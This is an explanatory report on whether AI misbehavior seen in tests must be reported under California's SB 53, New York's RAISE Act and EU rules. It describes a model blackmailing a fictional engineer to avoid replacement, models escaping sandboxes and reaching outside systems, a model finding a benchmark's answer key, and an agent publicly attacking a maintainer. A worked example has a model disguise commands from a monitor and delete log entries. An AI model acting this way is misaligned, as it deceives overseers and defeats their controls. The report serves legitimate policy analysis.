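# Whether AI misbehavior in tests must be reported under California, New York and EU rules

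## Evaluations, elicited behavior and incident reports

California, New York and the European Union require the developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority. California does so through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, and New York through the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in 2025 and amended in 2026. The EU's AI Act sets the general duty, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, explains how to meet it. The two state laws cover frontier models, which are very large general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A company that trains one is a frontier developer.

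The California, New York and EU rules each list particular events that count as incidents, so not all model misbehavior qualifies. The lists differ on loss of control, deception and how much harm must result. Many of the best-known cases of models deceiving or threatening people come from tests, and the testers often set out to produce the behavior. Understanding the definitions therefore requires some knowledge of how developers test their models.

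### What testers do, and why they push

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. It can take place before or after the public gets access to the model. Some evaluations give the model a fixed set of questions and score its answers. In others, called red-teaming, people look for inputs that make the model do something it should not. Newer models also work as agents, which run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages over many steps. To test an agent, a developer gives it tools and a task inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. Some sandboxes are less closed than others because a test of web research, for example, requires access to the web.

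*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by an international group of scientists, distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Ability is easy to underestimate, because a model can fail a task when the prompt is clumsy, when it has no tools, or when its safety training makes it refuse. Elicitation means removing these obstacles. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the target is the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with better prompts, further training or more computing time per answer. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation organization METR found that on some agent tasks, the elicitation method changed results much more than switching from one model version to another.

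Anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can undo its refusals with some further training, so the DeepMind paper also recommends testing models whose safeguards do not hold back their abilities. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, describes "helpful-only" versions, from which the company had removed the safeguards and the training against harmful answers. Anthropic pooled the scores of every version it had tested when it decided how much protection the model needed.

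Elicitation has no natural stopping point because, as DeepMind concedes, there is always some way to improve a model's performance. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) treats any result as a lower bound. METR's (2025) template for developers' safety frameworks, which draws on the EU Code, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, so a developer that follows it will deliberately collect alarming transcripts.

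Testers use a different method for tendencies. The situations that most worry safety researchers are rare in ordinary use, so testers write fictional versions of them and observe what the model does.

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

In one set of scenarios, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model at the start to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

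The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the successor as more capable but sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the successor's values differed. Earlier models also made such threats, but less often.

The rate depends on the scenario as much as on the model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred milder means when it had other options, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The testers therefore wrote the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or acceptance. Nobody could be harmed, because the engineer and the affair were fictional. Anthropic concluded that such extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit in the final model, though more common than in earlier models, and that they did not appear to reflect a tendency present in ordinary contexts.

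The finding was useful all the same. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* traces the behavior largely to a gap in training: the great majority of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chat, with no practice in using tools. The company changed the training, and every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely on a later version of the test. (The figure of 96% that the same post gives for Claude Opus 4 comes from that later version, which Anthropic ran on several companies' models.)

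In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a newer round of simulations on models from six companies. They write that their findings "are not real-world incidents", but they consider them early warning signs. They also caution that they went looking for failures and often tailored the details of a scenario to the models they were testing, so their rates give only a rough idea of how often a behavior arises.

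A model may also recognize that a test is fictional, which makes the test less reliable. Anthropic's classifier flagged possible remarks about being tested in 5 of 414 audit transcripts for Claude Opus 4. The problem had grown with Claude 4.6. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that outside testers at Apollo Research saw so much of it that they did not think their evaluations could provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. It also recommends that evaluation reports record the elicitation procedure. Without that record, outsiders can hardly tell whether testers provoked a behavior or found it by chance, and part of California's reporting duty depends on that distinction.

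### Where misbehavior can occur

The blackmail test is the clearest example of a test designed to elicit the behavior that the testers then observed. Every part of the scenario, from the affair to the lack of alternatives, served that purpose.

A model can also misbehave in a test designed to measure something else. In March 2026 Anthropic published an account, which *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses, of Claude Opus 4.6 finding the answer key to BrowseComp, a benchmark that measures skill at web research. The testers had not set out to measure that behavior. The 2026 events in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on outside systems raise the same difficulty, with more at stake.

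Companies also use their models for ordinary internal work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Staff often use helpful-only versions for research, and an internal research system might be able to execute code on company servers or modify production systems, which a public chatbot cannot do. A revised text of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before their release, and that developers can use their most capable models to help build the next ones. Internal use can overlap with testing. Anthropic evaluated how well Claude Opus 4 could do AI research partly by observing the model in real use at the company.

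Most people picture AI incidents as happening in public deployment. Lynch and colleagues describe one that did, in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that gives models broad permissions and tools for personal use. It then published a personal attack on the maintainer to make him reverse the decision. The case closely resembles the blackmail scenario, but the target was a real person.

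### How a finding leaves the company

The public learned of the blackmail test from the system card, a document that describes a model's purpose, test results and safety features. Publishing these cards was voluntary in May 2025, and Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic, unlike some other leading companies, had launched its new models with a full safety report. SB 53 now requires a published transparency report for each new frontier model, as the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains.

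Developers publish a system card when they release a model, which can be long after they learn of the behavior it reports. The Claude Opus 4 card disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version, found high rates of scheming and deception, and advised against deploying that version even internally. The public learned this only when a later version was released. Anthropic believed the released version behaved roughly like other deployed models, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version.

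Some findings reach regulators through risk assessments. Under SB 53, the largest frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind. The bill's digest, reproduced by the law firm Sidley, describes a confidential channel for these summaries, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that the office does not receive the underlying evaluation data. In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code submits a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, before placing a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy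 Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and the developer's assessment and mitigation of systemic risk.

Incident reports, by contrast, are due within a set time after an event. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU Code, the deadline depends on the damage; the law firm BCLP cites two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

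The public may never see such a report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* observes that reports in California go to the Office of Emergency Services, which lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior. The statute, as reproduced on CounselStack, lets the office pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and requires it to produce an anonymized summary every year. The statute also treats incident reports and internal-use risk assessments as separate documents, so describing a behavior in one does not count as filing the other. Publishing something like the blackmail test in a system card would not settle whether the developer had to file an incident report.

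### Near misses and harm conditions

Whether an event must be reported can depend on its outcome as well as its setting. Under a harm condition, an event is reportable only if death, injury or other listed damage has occurred. This excludes near misses, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes as events that could have caused harm but did not.

Older industries deliberately collect data on near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives two examples: the international rules for aviation accidents require no-blame investigations of near misses, and the Basel II framework for banks treats near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no comparable system is in wide use for AI.

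Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's definition and the AI Act's "serious incident" both require it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Most of SB 53's categories require harm, but one covers a model deceiving its developer even if no one has been hurt, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Coverage of near misses is uncommon enough that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades reporting systems, scores it separately from the existence of a legal duty to report.

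Experts also disagree over when in a model's life reporting should begin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes incident reporting as covering potentially harmful failures and misuse during development as well as deployment, which is broad enough to include behavior in tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents adverse event reporting as a way to monitor what models do after deployment. SB 53 grew out of that report's recommendations.

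If a law requires reporting only when behavior causes harm, it can exclude most test behavior without mentioning tests, because a working sandbox prevents real damage. A law can also, or instead, include a clause that excludes behavior because it occurred during an evaluation.

Some alarming tests are not near misses. The blackmail in Anthropic's scenario could not have hurt anyone however the run ended, and it is useful for what it suggests about how models might behave in other situations. A model that gets out of its sandbox and reaches a real website is closer to an aviation near miss, because it could have done real damage. Whether a developer must file an incident report depends on which settings and outcomes each law covers.

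## California's SB 53 and its evaluation exclusion

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires every frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents", as defined in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, to the state. Developers need not disclose other events unless another part of the Act requires it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have further duties, and only they face fines.

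### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident. In paraphrase, and with short names that the Act does not use, they are:

- Weight theft: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized copying or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: harm that follows when a catastrophic risk materializes.
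- Loss of control: loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside certain evaluations and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Weight theft, catastrophic harm and loss of control all carry a harm condition. Deception does not.

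The amount of harm required depends on the type of incident. For weight theft and loss of control, one injured person is enough, but property damage of any amount is not. If a model escaped its developer's control and erased a bank's records, causing $900 million in damage but no injuries, this would not be a loss-of-control incident. It would not count as catastrophic harm either, because the property damage threshold for catastrophic risk is $1 billion.

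That definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All the damage must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
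- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

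The definitions of the three kinds of incident that require harm don't mention evaluations. If a model broke out of a red-teaming exercise and injured someone, the developer would have to report it, even if the testers had been trying to make the model break out. Such cases should be rare, because a working sandbox prevents injuries. The harm condition also excludes many incidents outside tests. For example, if a developer cannot shut down a model for a week but nobody gets hurt, the loss of control is not reportable.

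The Act does not define "loss of control". It also does not define the nearest phrase, evading the control of a developer or user, which appears in its definition of catastrophic risk. This may matter little as long as the category requires an injury, since an injury is easier to recognize than a loss of control. It would matter more if the Legislature removed that requirement.

### Deception, element by element

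An event falls in the deception category only if it meets all five elements. The definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces from the code cover "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk". None of them defines deceptive techniques, controls, monitoring, evaluation or a material increase in risk.

SB 53 refers to "deceptive techniques", and deception usually implies an intention to mislead, which is difficult to establish in a person and harder still in a model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), makes this point about OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July 2026. Their behavior looks deceptive because they bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to answer the test, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and the public reports did not reveal whether they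 had tried to hide what they did. The word "techniques" offers a way around the problem of intent, because a court could consider what the model did, such as forging a log or giving a false account of its own actions, without considering its motives. Even on that reading, a model that exploits a security flaw and doesn't hide its tracks has broken a control without obviously deceiving anyone.

The deception must be "against the frontier developer," the company that trained the model. Lying to a customer or a stranger does not count. During testing, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it was a person with impaired vision, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. OpenAI was not the target of that deception. Outside evaluators such as METR are a harder case. A model that deceives one of them has not literally deceived the developer, but a developer that relies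 on the evaluator's results might be misled.

*To subvert the controls or monitoring.* Arnold and Llerena mention a case from METR in which a model was asked to update a web app and instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. This was deceptive, but it subverts monitoring only if "monitoring" includes checking the quality of the work, which stretches the word. A sandbox, a limit on permissions or a program that reads the model's commands fits "controls or monitoring" more easily. Because "to subvert" describes an aim, a failed attempt might also qualify.

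The evaluation exclusion is the phrase "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." The next part compares its two competing readings.

The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk," but the Act gives no baseline for the increase. The baseline could be the risk just before the event, the developer's last assessment, or other models on the market. It is also unclear whether the deception must itself create danger, for instance by switching off the monitor on a model that can design weapons, or whether it only has to reveal a danger that already existed. The word "demonstrates" fits the second reading better. Under that reading, a harmless episode could qualify if it showed that the model was much more dangerous than its developer had thought.

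Arnold and Llerena expect this last element to be the hardest to satisfy. They note that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so greater ability alone proves little, and that an event with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe. They also point out a circularity, since a developer may need an investigation to learn whether an event involved deception or increased the risk, but incident reports are supposed to supply that kind of information.

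Nobody would have had to report the blackmail test on Claude Opus 4 as a critical safety incident, because it does not meet several of these elements. The model openly threatened a fictional engineer at a fictional company, in a scenario that Anthropic had written to elicit such conduct. Extortion is among the crimes listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, but nothing in the scenario could have harmed 50 people.

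### What "this behavior" refers to

On the narrow reading of the exclusion, "this behavior" means the conduct just described in the sentence, deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, so only a test built to bring out such deception is exempt. Arnold and Llerena read the clause this way. They consider this element "arguably met" because OpenAI's July test measured skill at cyberattacks and, in their view, was not designed to elicit the deceptive technique in question.

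On the broad reading, any safety evaluation is exempt. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* applies this reading to the same test, reporting that the Act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED does not argue for the reading, but a developer's lawyer could. In the Act's opening findings, the Legislature states that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, and a model under test usually has not been deployed. A developer that switches off a model's safeguards to see the worst it can do might also argue, with some justification, that it designed the test to elicit dangerous behavior in general.

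The narrow reading fits the words better. If every evaluation were exempt, the phrase "designed to elicit this behavior" would be redundant. The drafters used no such limit elsewhere in the same section, which says a company does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Section 5 of the bill calls for a liberal construction that serves the Act's purposes, which weighs against reading an exception widely. The Act also covers incidents before release, despite the finding about post-deployment impacts. Another finding describes incident reporting as a way for the government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge, and the official report form must ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

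Even the narrow reading leaves some tests in doubt. In open-ended red-teaming, testers look for anything that might go wrong, usually including deception. Whether they have "designed" the exercise to elicit deception depends on how specific a design must be. A related problem arises when a model goes beyond the misconduct testers asked for. KQED reports that a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a closed environment and send word once it was out. The model did so, then took several further steps, which were not the point of the test, to reach the wider internet. If a model in that position also deceived its developer, the exclusion would depend, under a strict version of the narrow reading, on whether the testers sought that particular deception. Under a looser version, it would depend only on whether they sought a breach of controls.

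The developer controls most of the evidence on this point. It writes the test, knows its purpose, and is the first to decide whether the exclusion applies. The Act does not require the developer to record that purpose beforehand, and a developer that describes its tests in general terms can more easily claim the exclusion afterwards.

No agency can settle the matter by regulation. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt rules on incidents only to recognize equivalent federal reporting requirements. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comments on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must review only those three definitions each year, not the definition of "critical safety incident". A court could decide the matter if the Attorney General sued a developer for failing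 to report. The state's view is only partly known. An official of the emergency office told a hearing in August 2026 that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, but an event can miss the threshold on any of the five elements. The Legislature could also reword the clause, and OpenAI has asked for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

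### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests how well a new frontier model repairs software. It puts the model in a sandbox with a faulty program and blocks internet access. A monitoring program reads the model's commands and raises an alarm if one tries to connect. The model infers that someone has already published a fix online. It finds a gap in the block, disguises its command to evade the monitoring program, downloads the fix, and deletes the log entry. Two weeks later, an engineer notices that the log is incomplete.

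Nobody is hurt, so the categories for weight theft, catastrophic harm and loss of control do not apply, but the deception category might. Disguising a command and deleting a log entry are deceptive techniques on almost any definition. The model used them against the developer, which runs the monitoring program and keeps the log, and subverted both a control and the monitoring.

The result then depends on the exclusion. On the narrow reading, the exclusion does not apply, because the developer built the test to measure skill at repairing software, not to elicit deception. On the broad reading, it applies only if a test of coding ability counts as a safety evaluation. Many tests of ability serve both marketing and safety, and the Act does not distinguish between the two purposes.

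If the exclusion does not apply, the developer still has to consider catastrophic risk. It could argue that the model only downloaded public code to finish a harmless task. A critic could answer that the developer relied on a monitor when it judged the model safe, and that a model that hides its actions from that monitor during a routine task could also do so during a dangerous one. The critic's case is stronger if the model also has advanced skills in hacking or biology, because those skills connect the deception to one of the listed routes to catastrophe. If the model is weaker, the developer's position is reasonable, and the developer need not report the same deleted log entry.

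A developer might instead run the test to see whether the model will tamper with the log, planting a reason to cheat and leaving the log open to editing. If the model then does exactly what it did before, both readings exempt the event, however much it reveals about catastrophic risk. The two tests could produce identical transcripts and equally good evidence about the model, but only the first could trigger a duty to report.

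### How the definition changed in 2025

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, more demanding bill, SB 1047. The evaluation exclusion was in the text by July 8, 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, includes the exclusion and sets out amendments that Wiener had agreed to make. FastDemocracy's bill history shows further amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5, before Newsom signed the bill on September 29. The table compares the July texts with the law.

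| Kind of incident | July 8 text | Amendments agreed in July | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | No harm required | No harm required | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Risk of over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Number of people lowered to 50 | As in the July amendments |
| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property | Death, injury, or damage to property | Death or bodily injury |
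| Deception | Evaluation exclusion | Evaluation exclusion | Evaluation exclusion, plus materially increased catastrophic risk |
| First crossing of a danger threshold | Absent | Reportable | Absent |

The last row would have mattered most for test findings. Developers set thresholds in their safety protocols, such as the point at which a model could give serious help to someone making a weapon, and they normally learn from evaluations that a model has crossed one. The July amendments would have made the first crossing of each threshold a critical safety incident. Developers would then have had to report such a test result to the state even if it involved no deception or harm. The committee had in mind disclosures like Google's that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

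By September, amendments had removed this category and narrowed the others. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns", including limiting certain incident categories to events "that actually result in harm". In July, the theft of a model's weights had been reportable even if no one was injured, but this change removed that requirement. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also attributes the condition of death or bodily injury to the late amendments.

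Opponents of the bill had complained about its incident definitions in July. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called them vague and contradictory and asked the Legislature to "eliminate vague triggers". The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that companies might be investigated over assumptions about what a model could enable rather than over what it had demonstrably done. A harm condition answers both complaints because an injury is concrete and has already happened. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September 11 hearing that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener's summary of the amendments at that hearing did not mention the change to the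 incident definitions.

The record contains little about the exclusion. The July and September analyses only paraphrase the clause when discussing incident reporting, and nobody at the September hearing mentioned it. The exclusion is likely meant to spare developers from filing a report each time a deception test succeeds, and perhaps to avoid discouraging such tests, but this is an inference from the wording and from how developers work.

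The committee's case for regulating loss of control came largely from tests. Both analyses cite GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker, a model that copied its own code onto a new server in an experiment, models that hacked their opponents at chess, and the blackmail scenario. Both add that these behaviors raise substantial concerns even though researchers observed them "in research settings". Yet the bill the committee was analyzing exempted staged deception from incident reports. Relying on such tests is consistent with that exemption if the state receives their results by some other route.

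The Act defines the same term a second time in its whistleblower provisions, which are in the Labor Code. That definition covers foundation models of any size and includes the theft of weights that causes only property damage. It determines which employees the provisions protect and does not widen the duty to report.

### Filing an incident report

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The report form covers the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report. The trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. This is a particular difficulty for deception, where the facts determine whether there is anything to report. In the worked example, the Act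 does not specify whether the 15 days start when the engineer notices the incomplete log or only once the company has established what the model did.

When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The rule covers only critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have already occurred. If a model has escaped and is about to injure someone for the first time, the rule therefore applies only if the model has also deceived its developer in the way the Act describes. The committee's September analysis gives the discovery that a model helped develop a bioweapon as an example of an urgent incident. Under the final wording, that discovery would be an incident only if the weapon had already caused harm or the model had deceived its developer. The example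 fit the July wording better, because crossing a danger threshold would then have counted as an incident.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The Act also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

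The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. The office or the Attorney General must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before sharing them with other parts of government. CalMatters (2025) reports that even lawmakers may receive versions with trade secrets blacked out. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must send an anonymized yearly report to the Legislature and the Governor. It might have very little to aggregate in a given year because there are so few frontier developers and the definition is so narrow.

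A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The July amendments had set a maximum of $10 million for repeated violations that were knowing and dangerous. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

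### Other routes for test findings

Much of what developers learn in tests should reach the public through transparency reports. Every frontier developer must publish one when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and a system card can serve as the report. A small developer's report need only contain basic facts, such as the supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This requirement has no evaluation exclusion, so if a test designed to elicit deception formed part of an assessment, its results belong in the summary.

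The transparency report covers the assessments that a developer makes under its own published safety framework, so strange behavior in a coding test may fall outside it. Summaries can be short, and the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, though it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. A company that knew of serious deception in its tests and published a reassuring summary would risk breaking that rule, even if it had no incident to report.

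Timing is another limit, because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company releases a model. A warning like Apollo Research's about the early version of Claude Opus 4 could still reach the public as late as that one did. A company that never releases a model never has to publish a transparency report on it.

Large developers report on unreleased models mainly through the summaries of internal-use risk they send to the Office of Emergency Services. These are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. A developer's safety framework must describe how it handles these risks, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, so evidence from deception tests is clearly relevant to the assessment. However, the Act does not define internal use or specify whether running a model in an evaluation counts.

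These summaries are even less visible than incident reports. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. Under the final Act, developers send summaries to the state in confidence, only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and they are exempt from records requests. The clause that allows the state to share incident reports with lawmakers and federal agencies does not mention the summaries, and the yearly report covers only incidents. Arnold and Llerena criticize such restrictions in state laws because the summaries may describe deceptive behavior that falls short of a reportable incident. They also warn that companies have a reason to do less risk assessment if the duty to disclose arises only when they carry out an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

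Employees can also report a test finding to the state. The Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe this. The danger does not have to come from a critical safety incident, so an employee could rely on a deception test that the company had no duty to report. The September amendments removed this protection for contractors. According to the committee's analysis, it no longer covers outside red-teamers, who are often the first to see a model misbehave.

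## New York's RAISE Act before and after its 2026 amendment

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, while California was still revising SB 53. The act's definition of a reportable incident was much wider than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The rewrite, Senate Bill 8828 (S8828), became law on March 27, 2026, and replaced New York's definition with California's, including the evaluation exclusion.

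### Safety incidents in the 2025 text

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to report every "safety incident". It defined a large developer as a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models.

A known case of "critical harm" was always a safety incident. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, if a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled it. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

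The bill also listed four kinds of event that counted only if the way they happened gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm:

- autonomous behavior by a frontier model "other than at the request of a user";
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- the critical failure of any technical or administrative control, such as one that limits the ability to modify a model;
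- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

None of these four kinds required harm. The requirement of evidence was the only filter, and it had to exclude many cases because the first kind is very broad. For example, an agent that runs one more web search than its user wanted has acted other than at the user's request.

A developer had 72 hours to report to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The report needed only the date, why the event qualified, and a short description. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, argued in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) that this was no real burden, and drafted a two-sentence sample report.

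### Whether a test result could qualify

The definition of a safety incident did not mention evaluations. The drafters had considered them, since the same section excluded evaluating a frontier model from the definition of "deploy", but they put no such exception in the definition of an incident. The duty to report covered incidents "affecting the frontier model", whether or not the developer had deployed it.

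Under the bill, critical harm had to result from the "use, storage, or release" of a model, and running a test is a use. The bill defined deploying as using a model or making it available, except for purposes such as evaluation, and that exception would have been pointless if evaluation were not a use. The New York State Senate's earlier print had also listed a model's "creation", but the legislature dropped that word in the final print, which PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates to June 9. A developer's lawyer could have cited that change, since much testing happens while a company is still creating a model. Even so, a test could provide evidence of harm that would come from a later release.

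The word "incident" gave developers a better argument. The bill did not define the word itself, which ordinarily suggests something unplanned. If testers set out to discover whether a model will deceive them, and it does, the test has worked. Mowshowitz summarized the definition as "something in your safety protocols goes wrong" in a way that makes the company more worried about risk. That summary fits a model that gets out of its sandbox much better than a staged test that finds what the testers were looking for.

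Even if tests counted, a test of ability alone would not have been reportable. Suppose a helpful-only model gives a tester accurate instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. This is strong evidence of risk, but it matches none of the four kinds of incident, because the model did what its user asked, its weights stayed where they were, no control failed, and the tester had permission to use it. The bill would therefore not have required developers to report most cases in which a model first crossed a danger threshold. In July 2025, California's legislators briefly planned to make such cases reportable.

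Tests of tendencies had a better chance of qualifying. Nobody asked Claude Opus 4 to threaten the fictional engineer in Anthropic's blackmail test, so the threat was arguably behavior "other than at the request of a user", though the bill did not specify whether a tester counts as a user. The evidence requirement was harder to meet. Extortion is a crime, and the model made such threats more often than its predecessors, which could suggest a higher risk of autonomous crime in general. But Anthropic concluded that the behavior did not reflect how the model acts in ordinary contexts, and embarrassing one engineer is far less serious than causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the test probably fell short. A test in which a model sabotaged the monitor on a system that handles dangerous biology would have been much more likely to qualify.

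An escape from a sandbox would have qualified most easily, because the model does something nobody requested and a technical control fails. If the testers had told the model to try to escape, the first kind would no longer apply, but the control would still have failed.

The bill gave no baseline for the "increased" risk, a problem that SB 53 shares. But SB 53 requires the increase in catastrophic risk to be material, and the New York bill did not. If a test showed that a risk the developer had rated very low was in fact low, the developer would have had evidence of an increase.

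On the most natural reading, then, a test result alone could have been a safety incident, even if the model had harmed nobody and the developer had not released it. In the earlier example, a model disguises a command and deletes a log entry during a test of software repair. Whether the developer must report this under SB 53 can depend on the purpose of the test, but under New York's 2025 text the purpose mattered only if it affected whether the event was an "incident", because the transcript was the same evidence of risk whatever the testers had been looking for.

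### The wording New York took from SB 1047

New York's four kinds of event came almost unchanged from California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that New York drew on the California bill in *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also began its list with a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". It set the same 72-hour limit, which likewise ran from when the developer learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

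SB 1047's definition of an incident did not exclude evaluations either, though the bill exempted "reasonable evaluation" from some of its other duties. The main difference for tests is that SB 1047 covered an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", while New York required only that the incident provide evidence of an increased risk.

Suppose that a model in a sealed test environment tries to copy its own weights to a server the testers have planted. The attempt doesn't make the world more dangerous, and it lets the developer take precautions. Under SB 1047, the developer could therefore reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report. That argument fails under the New York wording, because the attempt is evidence that the model was already more dangerous than its developer had thought. New York's condition therefore suited contained tests better than SB 1047's,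 which few of them could have met. The legislative texts don't show whether New York's drafters intended this effect.

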